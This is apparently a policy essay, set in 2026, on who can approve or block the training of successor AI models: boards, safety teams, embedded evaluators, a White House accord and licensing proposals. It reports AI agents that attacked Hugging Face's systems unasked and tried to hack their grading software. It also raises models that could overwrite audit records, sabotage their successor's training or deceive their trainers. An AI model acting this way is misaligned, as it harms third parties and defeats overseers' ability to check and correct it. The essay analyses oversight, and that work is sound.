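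But a board that refused for several years to let Model B work on Model C would be rejecting the plan that investors had just funded. Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

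The harder problem is that directors don't carry out technical audits, so they rely on managers to do them and report the results. Stanford Law School describes how automation could make this worse. If a self-modifying system overwrites the records that connect its behaviour to somebody's decision, managers have nothing to audit or report to the board. Even with good records, a board that sees only management's summary will probably defer to it, as uninformed approvers tend to do.

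A board could easily strengthen its oversight by barring any new model from working on its successor until the board's safety committee has read the safety case and any internal dissent, and voted in writing. It could also let safety staff bring concerns to the committee without going through the chief executive. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, but in October its two members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They would need someone with first-hand knowledge of the training run to tell them what management had left out.

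## Safety teams and embedded evaluators as approvers

Most of the people who could tell a board what management has left out work on safety. Some of them know a training run better than any director, and unlike the run's managers, they don't earn promotion by launching it. Whether they could stop the run depends on their role.

### Builders, checkers and outside assessors

Some safety staff build safeguards. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, write the software that monitors AI agents, and secure the servers that hold a model's weights. They advise on training runs and can delay them in practice, because a run that needs a monitoring system shouldn't start until the system is ready. But a manager can decide to start without it. These staff are also poor judges of the safeguards they built.

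Other staff test the safeguards by attacking them or by looking for flaws in the argument that a run is safe. Most of these checkers also only advise. At OpenAI, the writer of a dissent report can't stop a run, but the September guidelines let the head of safety veto frontier reinforcement learning. The veto therefore belongs more to an executive than to a safety team. If the head of safety accepts the training team's reply, the run goes ahead even if the dissent report is damning.

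Outside assessors, such as METR and SecureBio, examine a developer's models and sometimes its own checks. They can publish or advise, but they can delay a developer only if it has agreed to wait for them. SecureBio's findings led OpenAI to correct GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but SecureBio could not have delayed the release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

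The companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes almost in full. The last column of the table covers who could use each layer to stop a training run.

| Layer | What the company promises | Power over a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure they don't hack other systems | Staff can raise an alarm |
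| Internal checking team | To empower a team to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Unclear, depending on what counts as fixing a problem |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess independently whether the controls work | None |
| Independent board committee | To have directors receive reports from everyone above and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Potentially decisive, if the board gives the committee that power |

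No one in the four layers has to approve a run before it begins. In the imagined cycle of Models A, B and C, staff could launch B's training at month 3 and start using B to work on C at month 8 without breaking the accord, as long as the monitoring was in place.

Suppose the checking team finds that the software monitoring B's agents misses a quarter of suspicious actions. The company has promised to give the team enough power to get this fixed. Under a strict reading of that promise, the team could halt the run until the monitor works, since a fix made after training ends would do little good. Under a looser reading, engineers could repair the monitor while the run continued. The companies will probably choose the looser reading unless their internal rules forbid it.

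The accord has no legal force, so no court could settle the question. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But they wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and both Zuckerberg and Amodei described the accord as only a start.

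The companies have since set some dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. There is no date for finishing an audit, so a company could hire its auditor on time, train Model B and set it to work on Model C before the auditor had reported anything.

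The accord leaves the quality of the audits just as open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its word even if its auditor accepted a narrow scope or assessed controls the auditor had helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter standards, but the gap is real. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, makes the broader complaint that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

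### What an embedded evaluator does

An ordinary auditor visits, asks for documents and leaves, while an embedded evaluator stays. This continuous presence is meant to let the evaluator learn about new training methods when staff adopt them, since two weeks or so before approval is too late to find out.

The best-known proposal for embedded evaluators is the first step of the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each frontier developer would give ongoing, "employee-like access" to a team from an outside organisation such as METR. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help to assess whether models behave as intended. They would examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to require it of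 other frontier developers.

An incident at OpenAI that summer and AI's growing ability to build its successors had convinced Amodei that development must slow down. In the incident, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hack the software that graded their work. Evaluators working inside a company would be better placed to notice something like this than an assessor who only tests the finished model.

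Embedded evaluators can't refuse a run under Amodei's plan. Their main job is to verify a company's claim that it has slowed down, so that rivals and governments can believe it. Amodei's November outline for legislation would make the evaluators' access compulsory and leave the power to block training to the government. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports both ideas. Amodei wants a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary judgement calls. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current state of the science, but still prefers a government that sometimes gets them wrong to companies weighing risks to the public themselves.

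Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, covers its costs by charging them fees, but a bank can't pick its examiners or cut their budget after a bad report. A developer that hires its own evaluators can do both. Since 2002, American law has partly addressed this problem in financial auditing by putting a committee of independent directors, instead of the chief executive, in charge of hiring and paying a listed company's auditor. The accord's board committees could do the same for AI evaluators without any new law.

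Bank supervision also shows the risks of evaluators being close to the companies they assess. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had placed at Goldman Sachs, after about seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it fired her, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. Whoever was right, an evaluator's employer may want to keep good relations with the company. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Embedded evaluators would need a similar rule, because frontier developers are the most obvious next employers for people with their skills and pay far more than nonprofits do.

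An evaluator's freedom to publish matters as much as its funding. Anthropic, for example, heavily redacted METR's report on its research. Some redaction is reasonable, because a full account of how AI speeds up research would help competitors. But an evaluator who can neither refuse a run nor publish the reasons for opposing it can do little except persuade. Khan's idea of filing a confidential full version with a regulator would help, especially if the evaluator could always publish its overall conclusion.

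### The case for a safety-team veto

The argument for giving safety staff a veto is that they have both access and skill, and they see problems early. An engineer who monitors a successor model's training sees strange behaviour on the day it happens and hears colleagues' informal doubts about it, while a director or regulator has to wait for a report.

A refusal costs less when approvers see the work early. If an approver objects while the training team is still designing a reward scheme, the team can change a few lines of code. After two months of training, the same objection could mean discarding a run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and managers will look much harder for reasons to dismiss it.

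Knowledge helps only if somebody acts on it, though, and the earlier model of an approver can show how much this matters. Let *a* again be the chance that a proposed run is good, and *E* the chance that the approver discovers the truth. Now add *h*, the chance that an approver who discovers a bad run refuses it and the refusal holds. The probability of a good decision becomes

*a* + (1 − *a*)*Eh*

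With *h* = 1, this is the same as the earlier formula. The figures below are invented, with *a* at 0.7 throughout.

| Approver | *E* | *h* | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team with a weak veto | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| Regulator working from filings | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Safety team with a protected veto | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.87 |
| Regulator with embedded evaluators | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.89 |

The safety team finds twice as many bad runs as the regulator working from filings, but it stops fewer if its refusals seldom hold. The two would stop equally many at *h* = 0.45. The last row shows the division of labour Amodei proposes, in which people inside the company find the problem and someone the company can't dismiss refuses the run.

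The formula leaves out good runs that an approver blocks by mistake. It also treats *E* and *h* as independent, when they are probably linked. Staff who expect their managers to overrule them have less reason to investigate a faint warning sign, so a weak veto may lower *E* too.

### Why safety staff might not refuse

Safety staff depend on the company for their salaries, and often for most of their wealth. If a researcher holds $5 million in shares and a delay would cut the price by a tenth, refusing the run would cost them $500,000. Their stake is much smaller than a founder's, but it may be a large part of what they own. OpenAI seems to recognise the pressure. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

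Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a researcher who falls out with one of them has few other places to do the same work. Many safety staff also joined because they believed their company was the most likely to get AI right, which makes it hard for them to accept that a particular training run should stop, especially if stopping would put a less careful rival ahead.

A safety team's refusal may not last, because whoever grants a veto inside a company can usually take it away. The standard example is OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other teams. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken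 second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised share.

OpenAI's leaders publicly promised resources to the company's superalignment team, but the promise lasted less than a year. A promise to respect the safety staff's refusals would have depended on the same leaders. The team did research and had no veto, and safety work at OpenAI continued after it was disbanded.

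Staff who left were not free to speak either. In the same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about confidentiality agreements, six of them anonymously. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, according to the New York Post (2024). The signatories wrote that such agreements kept them from raising concerns, "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues" (quoted in The Hill). They asked for a promise of no retaliation and an anonymous way to warn the public and regulators.

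More recent evidence comes from company emails that The New York Times obtained and described on the day of the White House accord. OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball's summary of the report, executives pushed for faster testing, which then took place without adequate security checks. The staff had noticed the problem in time but had no power to delay the testing.

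### What would make a refusal hold

A company could write a stronger veto into its rules in an afternoon. The details that matter most are familiar from other industries.

A head of safety who reports only to the chief executive is reviewing the projects of the person who sets their pay. US rules for large banks require the chief risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. An AI developer could copy this and let the board committee, not management, set the head of safety's pay and bonus. The head of safety would also lose less by refusing a launch if they held shares that the company can't cancel and that they can't sell for several years.

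**Protection from dismissal.** Under European banking law, a bank can't remove its head of risk without prior approval from the directors who supervise management. A similar rule for successor training would also have to protect the safety head's refusal to approve a run. Otherwise, a chief executive could reorganise the safety team, appoint a friendlier head and resubmit the same run a week later. One solution would be for a refusal to stand until the board votes to lift it, even if the safety head has been replaced.

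This protection would make it harder to remove a head of safety who is incompetent or who refuses runs to win an argument over resources. Requiring written reasons for a refusal and letting the board lift it would deal with most such cases, and fixed terms of three or four years would deal with the rest.

If a training run needed the head of safety's approval before it could start, rather than being subject to their veto, it couldn't go ahead just because they were on holiday or hadn't heard about it. This would also address the worry that leaders will quietly withdraw the veto. Management could still overrule the head of safety, but only through a recorded board vote, with the safety team's objections attached and a copy sent to any interested regulator.

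Staff need someone outside the company to report to when the board is the problem. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. This meets part of what "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," an open letter with thirteen signers, asked for in 2024. The law probably doesn't cover embedded evaluators, who work for another organization, so their contracts would have to give them the same right. A report can't stop a training run unless the official who receives it has the power to act, and no American agency can currently order a developer to halt a run because it is dangerous.

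The December deadlines give the companies an opportunity to adopt such rules, since each must have minimum internal standards by the end of January. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's account of their dismissal from OpenAI suggests starting with protection from dismissal. Colleagues who have seen a safety lead lose a job will remember it when they are promised a veto.

### What staff say they cannot do alone

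Even a well-protected veto applies to only one company. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The statement had 1,134 signers on the first day and more than 1,200 soon afterwards.

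They were asking for the means to slow down if it became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they went to Washington because no company could slow down alone. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. The same concern would weigh on a head of safety who was convinced that Model B was risky but expected a rival to train something equally risky the next month.

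Who signed matters more here than how many did. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. Two months later, OpenAI's guidelines made the chief scientist one of the three people who can veto a frontier reinforcement learning run. So Pachocki had already said, in effect, that a company needs outside help to use that power for long.

The statement is weaker evidence about ordinary safety staff. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Signing took no courage at a company whose chief executive agreed. The claim that nobody can slow down alone also suits leaders who don't want to slow down.

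OpenAI kept its place at the frontier after pausing training for two weeks that same month. A safety team with a protected veto could probably win a delay of a few weeks at one company, which is often enough to repair a monitor or finish a test. If it asked for a year, management would answer that competitors would use the year to get ahead, and many of the safety staff who signed in July would find that hard to dispute.

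## Licensing by a national regulator

A national regulator could refuse the same kind of training run at every company in the country, so a cautious developer would lose less ground to domestic rivals than if it stopped alone. The usual tool is a licence, which makes an activity unlawful without the regulator's permission. Neither American nor European law requires a licence for a training run, so the details have to come from proposals and from industries that already require licences.

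### From application to appeal

If a country adopted the two nuclear-style permissions, the developer in the imagined cycle would need a training permit for B by month 3 and a use licence by month 8.

Because the successor model would not exist yet, the first application would be a plan covering how much computing power the training run will use, which tasks the existing model will do, who will check its work, how the company will protect the successor's weights, and what would make the company stop the run. The regulator should also require the company to submit any internal dissent, such as the reports OpenAI's guidelines call for, since applicants seldom volunteer weaknesses in their applications.

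Outside testers would then examine A, because A would do much of the work of building B. They would mainly check whether A might sabotage the training run, and the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests on older models could serve as a rough template. By month 7 the testers would have an early copy of B and could measure its abilities directly. The use licence would therefore rest on better evidence than the training permit, but a refusal would come after the developer had paid for the run.

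A regulator that approves the run would probably attach conditions, because nobody knows how B will turn out. It might bar A from editing the software that monitors it, or require the developer to stop and report if B passes a certain score halfway through training.

Once a permit is issued, someone has to check that the developer follows its conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant, and embedded evaluators could do the same job at an AI company. If the permit allowed the AI agents training a successor model to use 5% of the company's chips and the computing records showed 15%, an inspector on site could find out why that week.

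Withdrawing a licence would achieve less for a model than it does for an aircraft. After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. If a regulator withdrew B's licence at month 10, the developer could switch B off, but two months of B's work would remain in C's code and training data. The order would have to cover C too, perhaps by making staff recheck everything B had written. If nobody at the company understood that work, rechecking it could take longer than redoing it.

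A developer could appeal a refusal in court. American judges reviewing an agency's decision mostly ask whether it followed proper procedure and gave sensible reasons based on the evidence, so a well-explained refusal could survive even if the evidence was ambiguous. A developer that won could still lose a year waiting for the ruling. A small expert panel with a short deadline could hear the technical part of the dispute first.

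### What drugs, aircraft and reactors offer

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether approval regulation like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as government licensing that depends at least partly on experiments the applicant must run. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's system would suit AI poorly, though better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could reduce the problems.

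The history of drug approval shows why a regulator's silence should not count as consent. Under a 1938 American law, an application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time the company gave up in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Congress then required the FDA's explicit approval before any new drug could go on sale. OpenAI's June proposal, which would let a company release a model if the federal testers missed their deadline, is closer to the 1938 rule.

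The company had also given American doctors more than two million tablets for trial use, which the law barely controlled. The internal deployment of AI models is similarly loosely controlled today. The FDA now has 30 days to object before a company first tests a drug on people, and trials then expand in stages. Mark and Scher like this design because the regulator deals with the developer throughout development, which makes surprises after approval less likely. Successor training could also proceed in stages, with a few staff first using B on isolated machines, then B doing limited research tasks, and then B working on C.

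Carpenter and Ezell identify four places where the fit is weak:

- **The product is hard to define.** A drug is a fixed molecule, while a developer saves many copies of a model and keeps changing it.
- **The harms are deeply uncertain.** Drug regulators have decades of results, including the fact that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for successor models.
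- **Harm can spread.** A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so in that case the experiment itself did the damage.
- **Many parties share the work.** One company may train a model while others adapt it, host it or connect it to tools.

The fourth problem matters least for successor training, because one company usually does the whole job on computers it controls.

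Amodei prefers the aviation comparison. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his argument in June that models, like aircraft, should pass technical inspections before release. The FAA is good at tracking designs after approval because manufacturers need its agreement to major changes. But this gives them a reason to describe a new product as a change to an old one. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to a design the FAA had first approved in 1967. A developer would have the same reason to call a successor model an update of its predecessor, and it might have a plausible case because companies often build one model from another. The licensing law would need a test for when an update becomes a new model.

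Nuclear licensing comes closest to the right structure, with separate permissions to build and operate, and inspectors on site. The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows how badly a late refusal can go. A utility finished it in the mid-1980s, but local and state officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The plant received its federal licence in 1989 but closed without ever selling power commercially, at a cost of more than $5 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand explain much of that gap. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's core is likely to melt, and the commission aims for less than once in 10,000 years of operation, but no one can calculate a similar figure for a model that might deceive its trainers.

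### Law in force

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest binding rules on frontier models in the West, but it does not require a licence for them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, which could happen before training ends. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing.

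These duties clearly apply to models on the European market, but whether they apply to a model that a company uses only internally is an open question. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) examines it clause by clause. The Act covers companies that put an AI system "into service", which by its definition includes a company's own use of a system in the Union. It also covers systems whose output people use in the Union. However, it exempts systems and models made solely for scientific research, as well as development work on a product that hasn't yet reached the market.

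Suppose B is working on C at month 8 and will go on sale at month 10. The developer can hardly claim that B's sole purpose is research, but it can argue that everything before month 10 is development. If it never sells B, the development argument weakens and the research exemption becomes more useful. The developer could also point out that its researchers work in San Francisco, not Paris. A further passage excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others. Using B to build the next product seems essential to that product, but no court has decided the point.

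The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act addresses the danger more clearly, listing the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Companies may also be interpreting their duties broadly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test, to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI's report is weak evidence of what the law requires, since a company can report more than it has to.

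California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly. It requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, and to publish and follow a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But developers write their own frameworks, and no official has to approve a training run, an internal use or a release.

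Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an early 2026 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, reports that within 24 hours of OpenAI's first model release under the new law, SB 53, an advocacy group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking it. The two sides argued online because no trusted body existed to check. California may be starting to fill that gap. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster implementation of a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

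### Bills and proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement (the waiting period), and pacing the frontier. A company would have to complete a risk assessment each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. In the passages Lifland quotes, the government could veto or stop training, internal use or release, but a run would go ahead without a licence unless an official intervened. Only the outside testers would need a licence.

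The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further by pausing work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would file plans before development and need final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

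The charter is a developer licence, and the final approval is a release licence. Month 8 in the example falls between the two, when the department would be monitoring B but might not have to give separate permission for B to work on C. This depends largely on how the bill treats a model's ability to modify its own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with this ability, while Stan describes the ability as a warning sign the department would watch for. Even a ban might miss B, since B would be modifying C rather than itself.

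The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence, which the bill would prohibit permanently. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and some people would argue that today's models already do. Stan reports that the bill sets a higher bar, a system that beats people in most domains. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department could also change what counts as "advanced" AI as the technology develops, and would get complete access to developers' data centres and digital systems. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

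Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or weights on request. The bill would bar developers who did not comply from deploying a model, which it defines as giving access to anyone outside the developer, but not from training one or using it internally.

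The bill is slightly broader but much weaker than it first appears. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a covered training run, so the duty to provide information could begin at month 3. But developers only have to take part in the tests before release, not pass them. A developer whose model did terribly would get a report and could release the model the next day. The minimum fine for not complying is $1 million a day, or $90 million over 90 days, while Anthropic's contractual payments over a similar period come to about $17 billion. Anthropic's own proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would tie fines to worldwide revenue and raise them for repeat offences, which would make them much harder to treat as a business expense.

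The more important part of S. 2938 may be the plan it would require from the Energy Secretary within 360 days. The plan would cover automated AI development, among other things, and recommend licensing requirements. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced, but a summary from Sen. Blackburn's office describes a broader bill with a testing programme that has the same name as the one in S. 2938.

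Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a more modest plan in October. It would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The plan would not require companies to get permission, but a regulator could learn from the disclosures how much of the work AI was doing before deciding what should trigger a licence requirement.

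| Measure | Status | Start of training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Government could block | Government could block | Government could block |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Charter and advance plan | Monitoring | Approval required |
| S. 2938 | Bill | Information on request | Information on request | Testing required, with no pass mark |
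| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan | Proposal | Disclosure of AI's role | Disclosure of AI's role | Not its subject |
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice to the Commission for models bound for the EU market | Disputed | Testing and risk reduction, no approval |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No approval | Developer assesses the risk | Developer publishes a report |

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats may not support the Sanders and Casar bill, and President Trump, who resists such rules, could veto it.

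### Whether American courts would allow a licence

Mark and Scher think approval regulation could survive a constitutional challenge if Congress clearly authorised it. An existing agency probably couldn't create a licence on its own, because the Supreme Court expects agencies to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

Developers would probably argue that a training licence restricts free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence to publish encryption software, and lower courts treated his source code as speech. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms that produce a model but not its weights, which are instructions to a machine. They expect a licence to be lawful even if courts gave models some protection.

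The details of a licensing law could still conflict with the First Amendment. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and to go to court itself to defend a ban. If judges treated models like films, they might strike down a long review that put the burden of proof on the developer. Secrecy rules would face a harder test, because a condition that stopped researchers from publishing a training method would restrict speech directly. The government would have to show that publication posed an immediate and irreparable danger.

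### The case for a public regulator

Company leaders, directors and safety staff all gain when their company succeeds, whereas a regulator's salary doesn't rise when the successor model ships. A regulator also gets its power from elected lawmakers, whom voters can replace. Sen. Bernie Sanders said that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules" (quoted by Stan). His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* adds that developers promised to stop if their safeguards fell short and have done nothing meaningful to keep that promise. This is unfair to OpenAI, which had disclosed a two-week training pause a fortnight earlier, but OpenAI's leaders could have ended that pause whenever they liked.

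A regulator with no stake in the product can still be biased, because officials get blamed for approving something disastrous and get little credit for approving something useful. For the earlier run with a 70% chance of being good, a regulator who felt the blame twice as strongly as the credit would refuse once the possible harm exceeded about 1.2 times the benefit, instead of 2.3 times. That bias is probably safer when a catastrophe is possible, but applying it to every routine run would sacrifice a lot of benefit.

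A government can also want the models it regulates. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Roll Call reports that he rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. A regulator under a president who sees AI as a race with China might find it hard to refuse an American company a license.

### Too few experts, and rules that age

A regulator needs people who can find flaws in a training plan, and those people can earn far more at the companies. But it might not need many of them. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that, at this scale, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. If each developer made four covered runs a year and each run needed two permissions, the regulator would make 40 decisions a year. If ten reviewers spent six weeks on each decision, the regulator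 would need about 50 full-time staff, plus inspectors. These workload figures are invented, but the total is far smaller than the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has employed well over 2,000 people.

Ball is more sceptical of the rules than of the staffing. He doubts that officials could write any standard that improves on what developers already do, and thinks trying would probably make safety worse. He adds that advanced AI will change what good standards look like. He would rather have private bodies check whether companies follow their own safety policies, much as accountants check company finances for fees that average under 0.1% of revenue. He admits that companies could capture these bodies or reduce the checks to box-ticking. He also discloses ties to organisations in this field, including a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

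Numerical thresholds written into law become outdated. Kaplan wrote in December that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in both S. 2938 and SB 53. Models that advanced the frontier could therefore fall outside both. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could change the threshold only if Congress passed a resolution approving the change.

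Ball's argument is weaker against a licence that doesn't depend on detailed standards. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain stopped relying mainly on detailed rules for offshore installations. Each operator now has to write its own safety case, which the regulator has to accept before the platform operates. The operator supplies the technical knowledge and updates the case when the technology changes. Private verifiers would only check that a company was following its plan, while a regulator could also reject the plan.

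Someone competent must still judge a safety case, and the TASTE results suggest that experts often disagree about AI safety research. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, would still rather give governments blocking power than trust companies, despite "many huge problems" with that power. Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research than base decisions on safety cases. A regulator can count chips without deciding whether a model is dangerous, but the limit would slow careful and careless developers equally.

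### Capture in both directions

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Companies may get the regulator to go easy on them or to keep out their competitors.

The FAA's reliance on Boeing is a familiar example of regulatory leniency, and nuclear power provides another. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed it, and critics complained that it put promotion first. Congress broke up the agency and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A department that licensed the training of successor models while trying to beat China in AI would have the same conflict of interest.

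American airline regulation is the classic example of licensing that shut out competitors. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the main scheduled airline business, and approved none. The board was judging whether the market needed another airline, not whether the applicant was safe. A licence to train successor models should not depend on whether the market needs another developer.

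David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks Anthropic wants this second kind of capture. He accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to get favourable regulation, and he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Leaders of rival companies had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Stigler's theory would predict their support if the rules suited the largest companies, but we would also expect it if the danger were real and no company wanted to slow down alone.

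The proposals are better judged by their contents than by the motives behind them. Anthropic's June framework exempts companies below its revenue and spending thresholds, so a start-up wouldn't have to comply. A waiting period would set back the leading company the most, since its newest model is the one worth using for research. Sacks's charge is stronger for companies just above the thresholds. A new developer that had just crossed the spending threshold would need much the same safety cases, evaluators and security as one spending fifty times as much. Lawmakers could test how much the largest companies care about safety by charging licence fees in proportion to the computing power used and giving smaller applicants free access to government testers.

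## Government control without a licensing law

A government can control what an AI developer does even if no law requires the developer to get its permission. It can ask a company to hold back a model, hint that it might cancel contracts, or use a power that legislators granted for another purpose, such as export controls. Once companies expect reprisals for going ahead without its agreement, the government has de facto approval, meaning it controls in practice a step that legally needs no permission. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it has real authority without formal authority.

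The United States in 2026 is the clearest example so far. In June, President Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing AI models. By autumn, critics on the left and right were calling his administration's conduct a licensing system.

### What a licence has that a request lacks

A licence differs from de facto approval in four ways. The regulator publishes its criteria, so a company can tell in advance whether it is likely to pass. The regulator must give reasons for a refusal, so the company knows what to fix and outsiders can check the reasoning. It must decide by a deadline. The company can appeal to a court that can overturn the decision.

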